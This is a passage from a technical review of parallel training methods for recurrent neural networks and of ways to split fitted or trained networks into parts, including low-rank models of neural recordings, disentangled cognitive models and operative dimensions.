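| Original rules | (0.5, 8) | (0.5, 4) | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, 6) |
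| After round 1 | (0.5, 8) | (0.25, 8) | (0.25, 4) | (0.25, 7) |
| After round 2 | (0.5, 8) | (0.25, 8) | (0.125, 6) | (0.0625, 9) |

Because the unit started at 0, the second number in each final rule is the state. The entries in a row are independent, so the GPU can compute them together. Each round doubles the number of steps a rule covers, so 1,024 steps need only ten rounds.

With a nonlinear activation function, two steps no longer combine into one rule of the same form. Newton's method, introduced earlier, gets around this with a series of linear recurrences. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, refer to this approach as DEER. Write the update as h_t = f_t(h_{t-1}), and start with a guess for every state. The correction δ_t to the guess for h_t then follows

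δ_t = J_t δ_{t-1} + (f_t(h_{t-1}) − h_t)

The term in brackets is the amount by which the guesses violate the update formula at step t. J_t is the Jacobian evaluated at the current guess. It is a table of slopes showing how strongly each unit's new value responds to each unit's old value. A parallel scan computes all the corrections together.

For example, let h_t = tanh(0.9h_{t-1} + x_t), with inputs 1, 0, 0 and 0. A convenient first guess is that every previous state is zero.

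| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 0.762 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0.762 | 0.595 | 0.536 | 0.482 |
| After round 2 | 0.762 | 0.595 | 0.490 | 0.415 |
| Exact | 0.762 | 0.595 | 0.490 | 0.414 |

Each round makes at least one more state exact, which is why the method never needs more than T rounds.

### Why a dense network makes each round expensive

Joining two steps means multiplying their Jacobians. For 128 densely connected units, this takes 128³ multiplications, or about 2.1 million. An ordinary sequential step needs only 16,384, because it multiplies a matrix by a single state. If the Jacobians are diagonal, joining two steps takes 128 multiplications. Storing the Jacobians for a sequence of 2,048 steps takes 33.5 million numbers if they are dense and 262,144 if they are diagonal.

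Blocks of two units need almost as little computation as single units. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes 8 multiplications, so 64 blocks need 512. A layer of Cai and colleagues' ParaRNN has Jacobians of exactly this form, so Newton's method could in principle also process all its time steps at once. Cai and colleagues did not try this, and it would work well only if Newton's method needed few rounds.

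### Danieli and colleagues' ParaRNN

Danieli and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the Jacobians by changing the network. They took a GRU and a version of the LSTM in which a single gate controls both forgetting and new input, and made every matrix that acts on the previous state diagonal. Each unit's gates still receive the whole input, but they receive past activity only from that unit. A GRU layer of d units thus becomes d separate one-unit GRUs. In the LSTM, each unit has a memory cell and an output that influence each other, so the layer's Jacobian splits into 2×2 blocks.

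The units of a layer therefore cannot exchange information within the recurrence. Danieli and colleagues acknowledge that this could limit what the layer can compute, and rely on the feedforward layers that follow to mix information between units. Their language models are transformers with recurrent layers in place of attention. These recurrent layers alternate with feedforward layers and include a short convolution that combines neighbouring time steps.

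Three rounds of Newton's method were enough both before and after training, and longer sequences hardly affected the number. The backward pass is already linear, so it needs only one scan. Danieli and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 665 times over running the same cells step by step. Both versions use the split cells, so that figure measures the gain from processing time steps in parallel, not the gain from splitting the units. The baseline was also a simple sequential program. FlashRNN, which also runs step by step, is up to 50 times as fast as an ordinary PyTorch program, so a well-optimised sequential baseline would probably give a much smaller ratio.

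Mamba, a language-model design with linear recurrences, is a more useful comparison. On sequences of 512 steps, the fastest programs for the diagonal GRU and LSTM ran 2.6 and 1.5 times as fast as Mamba's recurrent layer on the forward pass. A full training step for a 7-billion-parameter model took 613 milliseconds with the GRU, 715 with the LSTM and 520 with a transformer. When generating text, the GRU and LSTM again have to work one token at a time. They produced about 35 to 37 tokens per second, compared with about 27 for Mamba.

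Danieli and colleagues trained models of four sizes, the largest on 138 billion tokens. The table shows their perplexities.

| Parameters | Transformer | Diagonal GRU | Diagonal LSTM | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 17.00 | 18.56 | 18.40 | 16.49 |
| 1 billion | 12.90 | 13.20 | 13.11 | 12.26 |
| 2.9 billion | 10.97 | 10.92 | 10.87 | 10.13 |
| 7 billion | 9.55 | 9.19 | 9.16 | 8.62 |

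The diagonal networks overtook the transformer at 2.9 billion parameters but never matched Mamba2. Results on standard tests were mixed. At the largest size, the GRU chose the right ending for 65.8 per cent of the short passages in the HellaSwag test without seeing examples first, compared with 62.2 for the transformer and 69.7 for Mamba2. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, all four models scored close to chance.

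A language model can work with separate one-unit cells if other layers mix their outputs. But the experiment had no dense GRU or LSTM to compare with, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by splitting. The closest evidence is from FlashRNN, where the perplexity of much smaller models was 0.1 to 0.4 points worse with blocks of 64 units.

### When Newton's method is fast

The number of rounds depends mainly on whether the network amplifies small disturbances. Gonzalez and colleagues measure this with the largest Lyapunov exponent λ. Over a long run, a tiny difference between two states changes by an average factor of e^λ per step, so it shrinks if λ is negative and grows if λ is positive.

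To see why growth is a problem, suppose that λ is 0.1 and a guess has the first state wrong by one millionth, while every later state follows the update formula exactly. The guess violates the formula by only a millionth in total, so the solver has almost nothing left to correct. But the error grows to about 1 within 140 steps, so most of the states are badly wrong. If λ is negative, a small violation means that the error is small too.

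Gonzalez and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently stable networks, the total computing time grows no faster than the square of the logarithm of the sequence length. They ran Newton's method on random recurrent networks with different values of λ, and the number of rounds rose sharply where λ crossed zero. On an H100, the method was about ten times as fast as sequential evaluation for stable networks and about a tenth as fast for chaotic ones. It took all 30,000 rounds for 30,000 steps of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, but only three for a stable system that reconstructs the Lorenz state from partial measurements.

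Newton's method would probably be slow on the dense network that generated Cai and colleagues' simulated data. By the earlier estimate, small differences in that network grow by a factor of 2.5 per step, so λ is about 0.9. In contrast, Kozachkov and colleagues' stable modules, and combinations of those modules, have the property that makes the method fast.

Limiting a network's recurrent weights to keep it stable can also restrict its memory. Danieli and colleagues limited the size of these weights when training their language models, to keep the states from overflowing on long sequences. They used a looser limit in most of their small single-layer tests but had to remove it for parity, because it prevented the cells from learning the task. Without it, the diagonal GRU and LSTM both reached 100 per cent accuracy on sequences of 100 steps, while Mamba2 stayed near chance.

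However, a negative λ doesn't rule out lasting memory. The tanh(2h) neuron described earlier can hold a bit indefinitely, even though a small disturbance near either of its two stable values shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step. Gonzalez and colleagues found the same in a simulated particle with two stable resting places, where Newton's method remained fast although the region between them was unstable.

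They also suggest a way to interpret stable networks. Each round of Newton's method is a linear system, so a stable network is equivalent to a stack of linear systems with nonlinear links between them, whose height grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. This decomposes the computation into successive corrections rather than groups of units. In a dense network, each linear system generally has a different dense matrix at every time step, and one change of coordinates will not usually split all of these matrices.

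### Approximate Jacobians for dense networks

Another option is to leave the network dense and simplify only the solver. A quasi-Newton method uses only the diagonal of each Jacobian to compute the corrections. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) explains that, for M units, this reduces the work per round from the order of M³T to MT. According to the same paper, DEER and its variants still break down when a network has to generate trajectories that are unstable on average.

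The approximation affects how the solver reaches the answer, usually by adding rounds, but it does not change the answer. In every round, the solver checks its guesses against the full update formulas, and it stops only when the guesses match the dense network.

*A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) gives an extreme example with permutations of five items. The dynamics are linear, so Newton's method with full Jacobians finishes in one round, while the diagonal version needs nearly as many rounds as steps. The matrix of a permutation that moves every item has only zeros on its diagonal. For such permutations, the diagonal version carries no information forward within a round, so each round extends the correct states by only one step.

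The diagonal version did well on GRUs with random initial weights, where the entries of the Jacobian were small, on the order of 0.1. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) relates the speed of convergence to the size of the approximate Jacobian and its difference from the true one. Fast convergence is therefore not a test for separate units, because it can occur when the units barely influence one another or when all influences, including each unit's influence on itself, fade quickly.

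### Rearranging time instead of units

*Parallel Recursive LSTM* (Gaudreault and Mao, 2026) describes a model that runs in parallel without splitting its units. The model first turns each input into its own state. A gated nonlinear network then merges neighbouring states in pairs, merges the results in pairs, and so on up a tree. Eight inputs therefore need three levels of merging instead of eight consecutive updates. Within a merge, any unit can influence any other.

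This resembles a parallel scan, but the merges are not associative, so a different grouping gives a different result. The tree is therefore a new kind of network, not a faster way to run an ordinary LSTM. The parts one can compute alone are stretches of the sequence. For instance, the merged state for inputs 5 to 8 depends only on those four inputs.

Gaudreault and Mao trained the model on 15 formal-language tasks with sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested it on lengths from 41 to 500. In the best of ten runs, it reached at least 90 per cent accuracy on six tasks, compared with five for an LSTM, four for a plain recurrent network and two for a transformer. A smaller version with about as many parameters as the LSTM also solved six. As sequences grew longer, the model's running time increased much more slowly than the LSTM's. Gaudreault and Mao have not tested it on ordinary language, and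 note that a fixed tree may be a poor fit for some strongly sequential tasks.

### What speed says about the parts

Because the blocks are independent, an analyst can run one separately, just as a GPU can. With a recording of the inputs, the analyst can run a single pair of units from Cai and colleagues' network, or a single cell from Danieli and colleagues', without the rest of its layer. The analyst can then change a weight, remove an input or start from a different state, and see exactly how that part responds.

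But the speed of a part is no evidence that it has a meaningful role. A block with random weights or arbitrarily grouped units runs as fast as a trained one. The 64-unit size of Pöppel and colleagues' blocks suits GPU memory and is unrelated to how language divides into parts. Danieli and colleagues' largest GRU model has 32 layers with a width of 4,096, or roughly 131,000 one-unit recurrent cells. Each cell is easy to run alone, but finding out what it contributes still requires ablating it and following the effect through the layers that mix it with the others.

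## Models with separate parts fitted to brain and behaviour data

Unlike someone who builds a network from blocks, a neuroscientist who records a few hundred neurons usually doesn't know how they connect or what parts to look for. One approach is to fit a recurrent network to the recording and then look for parts in the fitted network. Several of the models fitted this way are low-rank networks.

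### Activity confined to a few latent variables

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied networks in which the total input x_i to unit i changes over continuous time:

dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j J_ij tanh(x_j) + I_i

Here tanh(x_j) is the firing rate of unit j and I_i is the external input. The recurrent matrix J is the sum of a random matrix and a low-rank one. In the simplest case, the low-rank matrix has entries m_i n_j / N, where N is the number of units. It then affects the units only through a single number:

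κ = (1/N) Σ_j n_j tanh(x_j)

Unit i receives κm_i. Without the random matrix, the network therefore settles at x = κm + I, which lies in the plane spanned by m and I, even if the network has thousands of units. The random matrix adds activity in the other N − 2 directions and, if strong enough, makes the network chaotic.

A number like κ is called a latent variable. Suppose every m_i is 1, every n_i is 2, and there is no random matrix or external input. At rest, κ = 2 tanh κ, which has stable solutions at about 1.915 and −1.915. The network can store one bit, like the single tanh(2h) neuron described earlier, but it spreads the bit over all its units, so ablating one unit in a network of 1,000 hardly changes κ.

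With K latent variables, the recurrent matrix is W = AB. The matrix B has K rows and computes the latent variables from the firing rates, and A has K columns and distributes the latent variables back to the units. For 154 neurons and four latent variables, A and B contain 1,232 weights, compared with 23,716 in a dense matrix.

### Fitting a low-rank network to recordings

*Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs* (Valente, Pillow and Ostojic, 2022) introduced a fitting method called LINT. It uses gradient descent to adjust the recurrent and input weights until the model's firing rates match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

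Valente and colleagues first tested LINT on simulated low-rank networks of 512 units that performed four tasks. The fitted networks reproduced the activity well, with R² (the share of variance explained) between 0.91 and 0.98. But the correlation between the fitted and true weights was only 0.39 to 0.57, because different matrices can produce the same dynamics. They argue that the part of n perpendicular to m and to the input vectors has no effect. After they removed it, the correlation was at least 0.93 for three tasks and 0.63 for the fourth.

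This argument is only approximate for tanh units. For example, the vectors m = (1, 2) and n = (2, −1) are perpendicular, but if κ = 1, the firing rates are 0.76 and 0.96, so n reads out 2 × 0.76 − 0.96 = 0.56 rather than 0. In large networks with suitably random weights, such contributions average out.

Valente and colleagues then fitted recordings from two monkeys that judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots, depending on a cue. A single latent variable explained 66 per cent of the variance for one monkey (727 neurons) and 57 per cent for the other (574 neurons), measured on task conditions left out of the fit. Adding latent variables helped very little. However, they had averaged the responses over trials, reduced them to 12 dimensions and subtracted each neuron's mean response across conditions. The result therefore concerns average task-related activity, which may be much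 simpler than activity on single trials.

LINT also works on artificial networks. A rank-one model reproduced dense networks trained on a similar two-context task. Truncating the singular value decomposition of the dense matrix instead took a rank of four or five to reach comparable accuracy.

### Why the latent variables are not unique

A network with one latent variable has nothing to split. With two or more, the fit does not determine what the variables are. For any invertible K×K matrix P,

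W = AB = (AP)(P⁻¹B)

The right-hand side describes the same network with latent variables P⁻¹z instead of z. For example, if one description has latent variables u and v, another has u + v and u − v. Both predict identical activity, so data on the neurons cannot distinguish between them.

LINT chooses a description by convention, taking the columns of A from the singular value decomposition. The resulting directions are perpendicular, so they need not separate independent signals. Suppose two independent signals s₁ and s₂ of equal variance reach two neurons, s₁ with weights (1, 0) and s₂ with weights (0.6, 0.8). The neurons' activity is then (s₁ + 0.6s₂, 0.8s₂). The direction (0.8, −0.6) reads out s₁ alone and (0, 1) reads out s₂ alone, but these directions are not perpendicular. If an analyst keeps (0, 1) and pairs it with the perpendicular direction (1, 0), the two readings have a correlation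 of 0.51.

### FacRNN

Li and colleagues choose among the descriptions by requiring groups of latent variables to be statistically independent. Their model, FacRNN, writes a low-rank network in two stages:

z_t = Bσ(x_{t-1}) + d + noise

x_t = Az_t + c + Uη_t + noise

The first line compresses the neurons' activity into K latent variables, and the second reconstructs the activity from them. The vectors d and c are constants, and Uη_t is the effect of any known external input. Substituting the first line into the second gives a low-rank network with W = AB. In this form the network is a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to compress data into a few random variables and rebuild it from them.

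The analyst next divides the latent variables into G groups, for instance four variables into two pairs. Training maximises the usual autoencoder objective, which rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the latent variables close to a standard normal distribution, minus β times a penalty:

PC = KL( q(z) ‖ q(z₁) × … × q(z_G) )

Li and colleagues call PC the partial correlation, but it is not the statistic that usually has that name. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here it compares the joint distribution of all the latent variables with the one they would have if the groups were independent. For two variables in different groups that are each positive or negative half the time, PC is 0 if their signs are independent and ln 2, or about 0.69, if their signs always match. PC does not penalise dependence between variables in the same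 group.

Once training has finished, the columns of A and the rows of B that belong to each group give one sub-circuit:

W = A₁B₁ + … + A_G B_G = W₁ + … + W_G

Mixing the latent variables within a group changes A_g and B_g but not their product W_g. The sub-circuits are therefore well defined as long as the groups are well defined, even though the individual latent variables are not.

They are still additive components, and a nonlinear σ mixes them. Without noise or external input, group g follows

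z_{g,t} = B_g σ(A₁z_{1,t-1} + … + A_G z_{G,t-1} + c) + d_g

so its next state generally depends on every group. Only if σ is linear do the latent variables have a recurrent matrix of their own, which is BA. Li and colleagues' second model, bdRNN, makes BA block-diagonal, either by learning A and BA and then solving for B, or by penalising the entries of BA outside the blocks. This separates the groups if the dynamics are linear.

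It does not work for tanh. Let A have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and let B be half of A. BA is then the identity matrix, so in a linear network each latent variable simply keeps its value. With tanh, and with c and d set to zero, the first variable becomes

½ tanh(z₁ + z₂) + ½ tanh(z₁ − z₂)

If z₁ = 1, the result is 0.76 when z₂ = 0 and 0.48 when z₂ = 1. FacRNN can be trained with a nonlinear σ because it penalises dependence in the activity and does not constrain BA.

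### A test with known parts

Li and colleagues simulated two independent chaotic systems with three variables each, the Lorenz system and Thomas' cyclically symmetric system, for 2,000 steps. They fitted a low-rank network to these six variables and used it to generate the activity of 20 observed units. They then ran each method on the data with ten random seeds.

All the methods reconstructed the observed activity about equally well, with an R² of roughly 0.85, and estimated W about equally accurately, but their latent variables differed. PC was about 0.86 for an ordinary low-rank network and 0.13 for FacRNN, while the true value was about 0.1. FacRNN's groups also matched the two original systems best. The ordinary network fitted the data but mixed the systems together, as expected when latent variables are not unique.

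Li and colleagues tried splitting the ordinary network after training with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for linear combinations of signals that are statistically independent, but this did not solve the problem. They explain that training without a penalty may produce latent variables that no linear recombination can separate, especially in a nonlinear model. A penalty applied during training affects how both stages of the model are learned.

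ICA was also poorly suited to the task, because it looks for six independent signals and the three variables of a Lorenz system depend on one another. A version of FacRNN with six groups of one variable also looked for six independent signals but separated the systems better than ICA, which supports training with the penalty. But when Li and colleagues tried every way of sorting the other methods' latent variables into two groups of three, the best sorting matched FacRNN's accuracy for some methods. Picking that sorting required knowing the true systems, and the number of sortings can grow quickly. Six variables can form two groups of three in only ten ways, but 12 variables can form six pairs in 10,395 ways. The experiment shows that ICA failed, but it doesn't rule out other ways of splitting the variables after training. A method that searches for independent groups after training would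 be a stronger comparison.

FacRNN tolerated some errors in the assumed group sizes. Its latent variables matched the true ones with an R² of 0.84 when it assumed two groups of four variables, and 0.78 when it assumed three groups of four. Both scores were higher than those of the other methods but lower than FacRNN's score with the correct sizes. The data came from a network of the same form as the fitted model, an advantage FacRNN does not have with real recordings.

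### Recordings from a monkey and a mouse

The monkey data cover 154 neurons in the motor cortex during 168 reaches from a central point towards eight targets. Li and colleagues fitted the models without hand-position data, then measured how well each group of latent variables matched the hand's horizontal or vertical position. With two latent variables, FacRNN raised the R² from about 0.5 to 0.65. With two groups of two, it reached about 0.8, higher than the other low-rank models with four latent variables. One of these was the method from *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues, 2024), which fits noisy low-rank networks using sequential Monte Carlo, a sampling technique. This method did worse than LINT here, but Li and colleagues note that its good results on a similar task had relied on labels for the reach direction.

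Li and colleagues conclude that each direction of movement needs more than one latent variable, but their supplementary results weaken this conclusion. When they fitted spike counts instead of firing rates, two single latent variables reached an R² of 0.76, or 0.81 with nonlinear compression and reconstruction.

They also checked whether the match depended on the choice of axes. FacRNN's groups matched horizontal and vertical position best, and the match dropped sharply for axes turned by 45 degrees. For models without the penalty, the match was not consistently better for either set of axes. The layout of the targets alone cannot explain FacRNN's result, because the eight targets form the same pattern after a 45-degree turn. Li and colleagues attribute the result to motor-cortex neurons that favour horizontal and vertical movement. Differences in how the monkey moved towards different targets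 might also contribute.

The recording provides little evidence that the two groups are independent. As β rose from 1 to 20, PC fell from 0.0165 to 0.0006, but the log-likelihood of held-out data only changed from 380.0 to 379.7, which is less than it typically varies between runs. Models with more and less independent groups therefore fit the data about equally well, and the choice of β determines how independent the groups are.

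The mouse data are a single trial-averaged recording of voltage across the upper surface of the cortex, with 150 images of 50×50 pixels taken over 0.75 seconds. During the recording, puffs of air struck the mouse's left whiskers 30 times a second. An ordinary low-rank network spread the resulting oscillation over several of its 12 latent variables. FacRNN with six groups of two latent variables confined it to one group. In this model, the statistical dependence was 0.201 within groups and 0.110 between groups, compared with 0.159 between groups for six groups of one.

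The number and size of the groups hardly affected how well a model with 12 latent variables reconstructed the images, but they did affect the circuit that Li and colleagues inferred. With six single variables, the oscillation's sub-circuit had strong links between the whisker areas of the two hemispheres, and the right secondary motor cortex influenced the right whisker area. With six pairs, the sub-circuit's most notable link was an excitatory one from the secondary somatosensory cortex to the secondary motor cortex. Li and colleagues tentatively relate other links in this sub-circuit to forming a memory of the air puff, but the experiment did not test the mouse's memory.

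A more basic difficulty is that the real-data models had no external inputs. The air puffs drove the oscillation, but the models could reproduce it only through connections between brain areas. Two areas that both followed the puffs could therefore appear to drive each other, an instance of the common input problem. Li and colleagues list the missing inputs as a limitation. The review *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026) describes BRAID, a model that includes measured inputs to separate their effects from internal dynamics. BRAID's predecessor, DPAD, separates latent variables that relate to behaviour from those that do not.

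### Limiting the information in each part

Models can also be fitted to an animal's choices. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023) developed the disentangled RNN (DisRNN) for this purpose in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*. Li and colleagues' 2025 preprint used the name DisRNN for a model that works differently and was later called FacRNN.

Miller and colleagues give each latent variable its own small feedforward network, which computes a target u and a weight w between the old value and the target:

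z_t = (1 − w)z_{t-1} + wu

Information must pass through a noisy channel, called a bottleneck, to reach the next time step, and through another to enter each update rule. A bottleneck multiplies its input by a learned number and adds noise of a learned size. It incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence between its output distribution and a standard normal distribution. If the multiplier is 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the output carries no information and the penalty is 0. Passing on a value of 1 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 adds a penalty of about 2.3 at every step. Training minimises the error in predicting choices plus β times the total penalty, so a bottleneck carries information only if doing so improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

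The open bottlenecks form a diagram of which variables influence which. To test whether this diagram is correct, Miller and colleagues simulated agents that repeatedly chose between two options whose chances of reward drifted over time. The first agent used Q-learning, in which each option has a value:

Q ← 0.7Q + 0.3r

Here r is 1 for a reward and 0 otherwise, and the update applies only to the chosen option. The network was trained on 1,000 sessions of 500 choices each. It used two of its five latent variables, and these closely followed the two Q-values. Given the record of choices and rewards, neither variable influenced the other.

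The second agent, an actor–critic, tracked its average reward and used this average to update its preference between the options. The network again used two latent variables, one that depended only on reward and another that depended on choice, reward and the first variable. It had recovered a cascade, even though its design allowed loops. For a third agent, which added up evidence until it reached a limit, the network found the agent's single variable. Two-unit GRUs often found the right variables for Q-learning but mixed them for the other two agents.

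Recovering these models required a suitable β. When β was too high, the network omitted parts and predicted less well, and when β was too low, the network predicted well but used unnecessary parts. Among the networks that predicted well, those with the fewest open bottlenecks reliably had the right structure.

Miller and colleagues then fitted the choices of 20 rats in the same task. With β = 0.003, the network predicted about as well as the best model designed by researchers, and with β = 0.001 it did slightly better, roughly matching an LSTM. For one example rat, the network used one latent variable at β = 0.03, two at 0.01 and three at 0.003. The third changed very slowly and altered how the other two were updated. The researchers' model also has three variables, including a slow one, but its slow variable affects only the choice. Models whose parts are connected differently can therefore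 predict about equally well. Miller and colleagues stress that their method produces hypotheses and does not guarantee that the brain works the same way.

Other researchers have since adopted the method. Liu (2024) applied it to monkeys playing a competitive game. Jain, Daw and colleagues (2025) used it in *Simultaneous modeling of behavior and dopamine with disentangled RNNs* to study mice whose dopamine signals were recorded during a two-option task. They trained a network on the mice's choices, froze it, and trained a second network to predict dopamine from the first network's latent variables and the current choice and reward. The second network's mean squared error was 1.66, compared with 2.22 for a baseline that ignored earlier trials and 1.67 for a Q-learning model fitted to dopamine alone. A Q-learning model fitted to choices predicted those choices slightly better than the first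 network did.

Jain and colleagues found that the same latent variables predicted both choices and dopamine. This overlap is partly a result of the design, because the frozen network had learned only variables useful for predicting choices. *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* extends the method to people learning a complex task with hidden structure.

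A simpler alternative is to limit the number of units. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) report in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* that networks of one to four units often predict choices better than classical cognitive models. With so few units, an analyst can study the whole network without first splitting it.

### Statistical and causal independence

FacRNN's penalty compares latent variables at the same time step, so one group can drive another without raising PC. Suppose a new coin toss sets the first variable to 1 or −1 at each step, and the second variable copies the first one's previous value. At any one time step the two are independent and PC is zero, yet the first completely determines the second one step later. In a linear model, BA would have rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), which bdRNN would not allow. Real neural signals usually change more slowly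 than coin tosses, so a delayed influence would often create some dependence within a time step too, but a low PC alone cannot rule out a causal link.

Finding such links requires an intervention, and a fitted model can suggest one. Valente and colleagues fitted a rank-one network to a dense network trained on the two-context task. The fitted weights revealed two populations of units, and silencing either population in the fitted network impaired performance in only one context. Silencing the same units in the dense network had the same effect, although the populations had not been apparent from the dense network's weights.

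They made a similar prediction from the monkey recordings. In the network fitted to the first monkey, silencing the 570 of 727 units with small weights had little effect on performance, which suggests that a minority of neurons supports the decision. They silenced these units only in the model, so testing the prediction would require silencing the corresponding neurons in a monkey during the task.

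## Ranking the weight components of trained dense networks

An analyst can read an artificial network's weights directly, so they don't need to fit a second model to its activity. They can use linear algebra to split the recurrent matrix exactly into components, but in a dense network almost every unit takes part in almost every component. A network of 512 units has 512 singular-value components, so the split makes the network easier to understand only if a few of them produce most of its behaviour, and it is difficult to find out which ones do.

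### Counting eigenvalue patterns

Almost all the recurrence features that Cai and colleagues counted in trained dense networks were R-1 or C-1, whatever matrix training started from. C-1 was more common, although the identity, one of the starting matrices, has only R-1 features. Networks trained to forecast transformer temperatures and weather had no features other than R-1 and C-1.

Proposition 2 in the same paper gives a reason to expect this whatever the networks learn. If the entries of a random matrix have a continuous joint distribution, then with probability one it has only R-1, R-2 and C-1 features. The proof in fact rules out R-2 as well, because it shows that all the eigenvalues are different. The 2×2 case is easy to check. A matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has two equal eigenvalues only if

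(a − d)² + 4bc = 0

If a, b and d are fixed and b is not zero, only one value of c satisfies this equation, and a random draw from a continuous range has zero probability of equalling it.

The second half of the proposition is the bound given earlier on the chance that a matrix of independent standard normal entries has only R-1 features. For ten units, this bound is already about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. By a standard result, such matrices have on average about √(2d/π) real eigenvalues for d units, or roughly nine for 128 units, and the other eigenvalues form about 60 complex pairs. C-1 features therefore outnumber R-1 features by more than six to one before training, so their prevalence afterwards is weak evidence that the network has learned periodic patterns.

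The identity matrix may not be a better test, even though it starts with no oscillations. Adding a small irregular change to it gives eigenvalues equal to 1 plus the eigenvalues of the change, most of which are complex. The resulting features may not behave much like waves. With γ = 0.99 and θ = 0.01, for example, a C-1 feature takes 628 steps to complete a cycle, by which time it has faded to 0.2 per cent of its original size, but it is still counted as a damped wave.

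Trained weights are neither independent nor normally distributed, so the numerical bound does not apply to them. But the argument about equal eigenvalues requires only a continuous distribution, and nothing in ordinary training keeps eigenvalues exactly equal. This is also why a dense network trained to copy a network with only R-4 and C-2 features still ended up with low-order features.

We can thus learn very little about training from the number of features of each type, but the values of γ and θ can be more informative. In another simulation, Cai and colleagues trained a dense network on 50,000 sequences from a source network with random normal weights. The trained weights and the distributions of γ and θ approached those of the source. Changes in these values during training could show, for instance, that a network is developing longer memories, but not which memories the task depends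 on, because the matrix has the same eigenvalues whether or not the network's activity ever uses the corresponding patterns.

### Why large components can be unhelpful

Singular values at least provide a ranking, from the component with the largest effect on the matrix to the one with the smallest. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, tested whether this ranking also identifies the components that a network needs. They trained dense networks of 100 tanh units with no restrictions on the recurrent matrix W. Each network follows

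x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + 0.1(W r_t + B u_t) + noise, where r_t = tanh(x_t)

Here u_t is the input, B holds the input weights, and r_t is the vector of the units' firing rates. The product W r_t is the recurrent input, the total that the units send one another.

Krause and colleagues trained 20 networks on each of two tasks. In the first, context-dependent integration, a network receives two noisy signals and a cue that marks one as relevant. It has to add up the relevant signal over time and report whether its average is positive or negative. In the second, a constant input sets the frequency of a sine wave that the network has to produce.

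Fewer than ten dimensions explained over 95 per cent of the variance in these networks' activity, but the singular values of their weight matrices fell off slowly and changed little during training. Networks initialised with a low-rank weight matrix tended to keep one. The rank of a trained matrix therefore depends heavily on its initialisation and is a poor guide to the complexity of the task.

Krause and colleagues next rebuilt W from its k largest singular-value components and ran the network again. They counted performance as equal to the original if the error was no more than four times that of the full network. By this fairly lenient standard, one example network needed 88 of its 100 components for context-dependent integration, and another needed 86 for sine waves.

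Performance did not improve steadily as components were restored. In one network, 60 components reproduced the paths of activity for both answers in one context. Adding the 61st brought the matrix closer to the original in squared error, but it sent the activity for both answers to the same endpoint, so the network gave the wrong answer in half of these cases. Krause and colleagues traced the failure to a small change in the dynamics where the activity begins each trial. Activity that set off in the wrong direction did not recover later in the trial.

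A matrix with three units shows how size and usefulness can come apart:

```
0.9   0    0
 0    0    3
 0    0    0
```

In a linear network with two components, the stronger one carries unit 3's value to unit 2 with strength 3, and the weaker one keeps 0.9 of unit 1's value at each step. If the task sends input only to unit 1, unit 3 stays at zero and the stronger component does nothing. Keeping only the stronger component would therefore remove the network's entire memory for the task.

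### Operative dimensions

Krause and colleagues therefore ranked directions by their effect on the network's next step. To remove a direction a, a vector of length 1, they replace W with

Ŵ = W − a(aᵀW)

The recurrent input then has no part that points along a. They start the full and altered networks from the same state, without noise, and measure the distance between their next states. The direction that produces the greatest distance is the first local operative dimension at that state. They then look for further directions perpendicular to those already found.

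In these networks, removing a direction a changes the next state by 0.1a(aᵀWr), which is largest when a points along the recurrent input Wr. Removing any direction perpendicular to Wr does not change the next state, so each state has only one local dimension.

To combine the results from many states, Krause and colleagues multiply each local dimension by the size of its effect, make the resulting vectors the columns of a matrix, and take the matrix's singular vectors. These are the global operative dimensions. Since each column is 0.1Wr, the method ranks directions by how much recurrent input the network sends along them during the task. In the three-unit example, all the recurrent input goes to unit 1, so that direction ranks first and the strong but unused connection is left out.

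These are called column dimensions because they describe the directions of W's output. A similar procedure finds row dimensions, which describe the patterns of activity that W responds to. The table compares how many of each kind the networks needed to match the original performance. The figures for operative dimensions are averages over 20 networks, and those for singular values come from one example network per task.

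| Ranking | Context-dependent integration | Sine waves |
|---|---|---|
| Singular-value components | 88 | 86 |
| Operative row dimensions | 27 | 41 |
| Operative column dimensions | 15 | 29 |

The reduced networks also followed nearly the same path of activity as the originals, in addition to reproducing their final answer. Adding dimensions changed performance smoothly, although the first few often made it worse because they mainly supported states late in the trial and could not support the activity needed earlier.

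The operative dimensions were only weakly aligned with the eigenvectors of W, so a list of recurrence features would not have identified them. Directions chosen by activity variance came closer, but the networks needed more of them to reach the same performance.

The results depended on which states Krause and colleagues sampled. For context-dependent integration, they took 120 states, spaced evenly along the average path of activity in each of eight conditions. Sampling random states, or too few points along the paths, gave much worse reduced networks. As the definition would suggest, a direction that is unimportant at the sampled states may be essential elsewhere. The reduced version of the three-unit network would fail in this way if a new input reached unit 3. The full network would pass the signal on to unit 2, but the reduced one would not respond.

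The calculation above also shows why there are few column dimensions. The recurrent input is W times the firing rates, so it cannot have more dimensions than the firing rates do. Krause and colleagues derive this limit and note that it holds however the network was trained. The number of operative dimensions therefore depends as much on the variety of activity that a task produces as on the weights. When the researchers trained networks to produce up to five sine waves at once, the activity became more complex and the number of operative dimensions rose with it.

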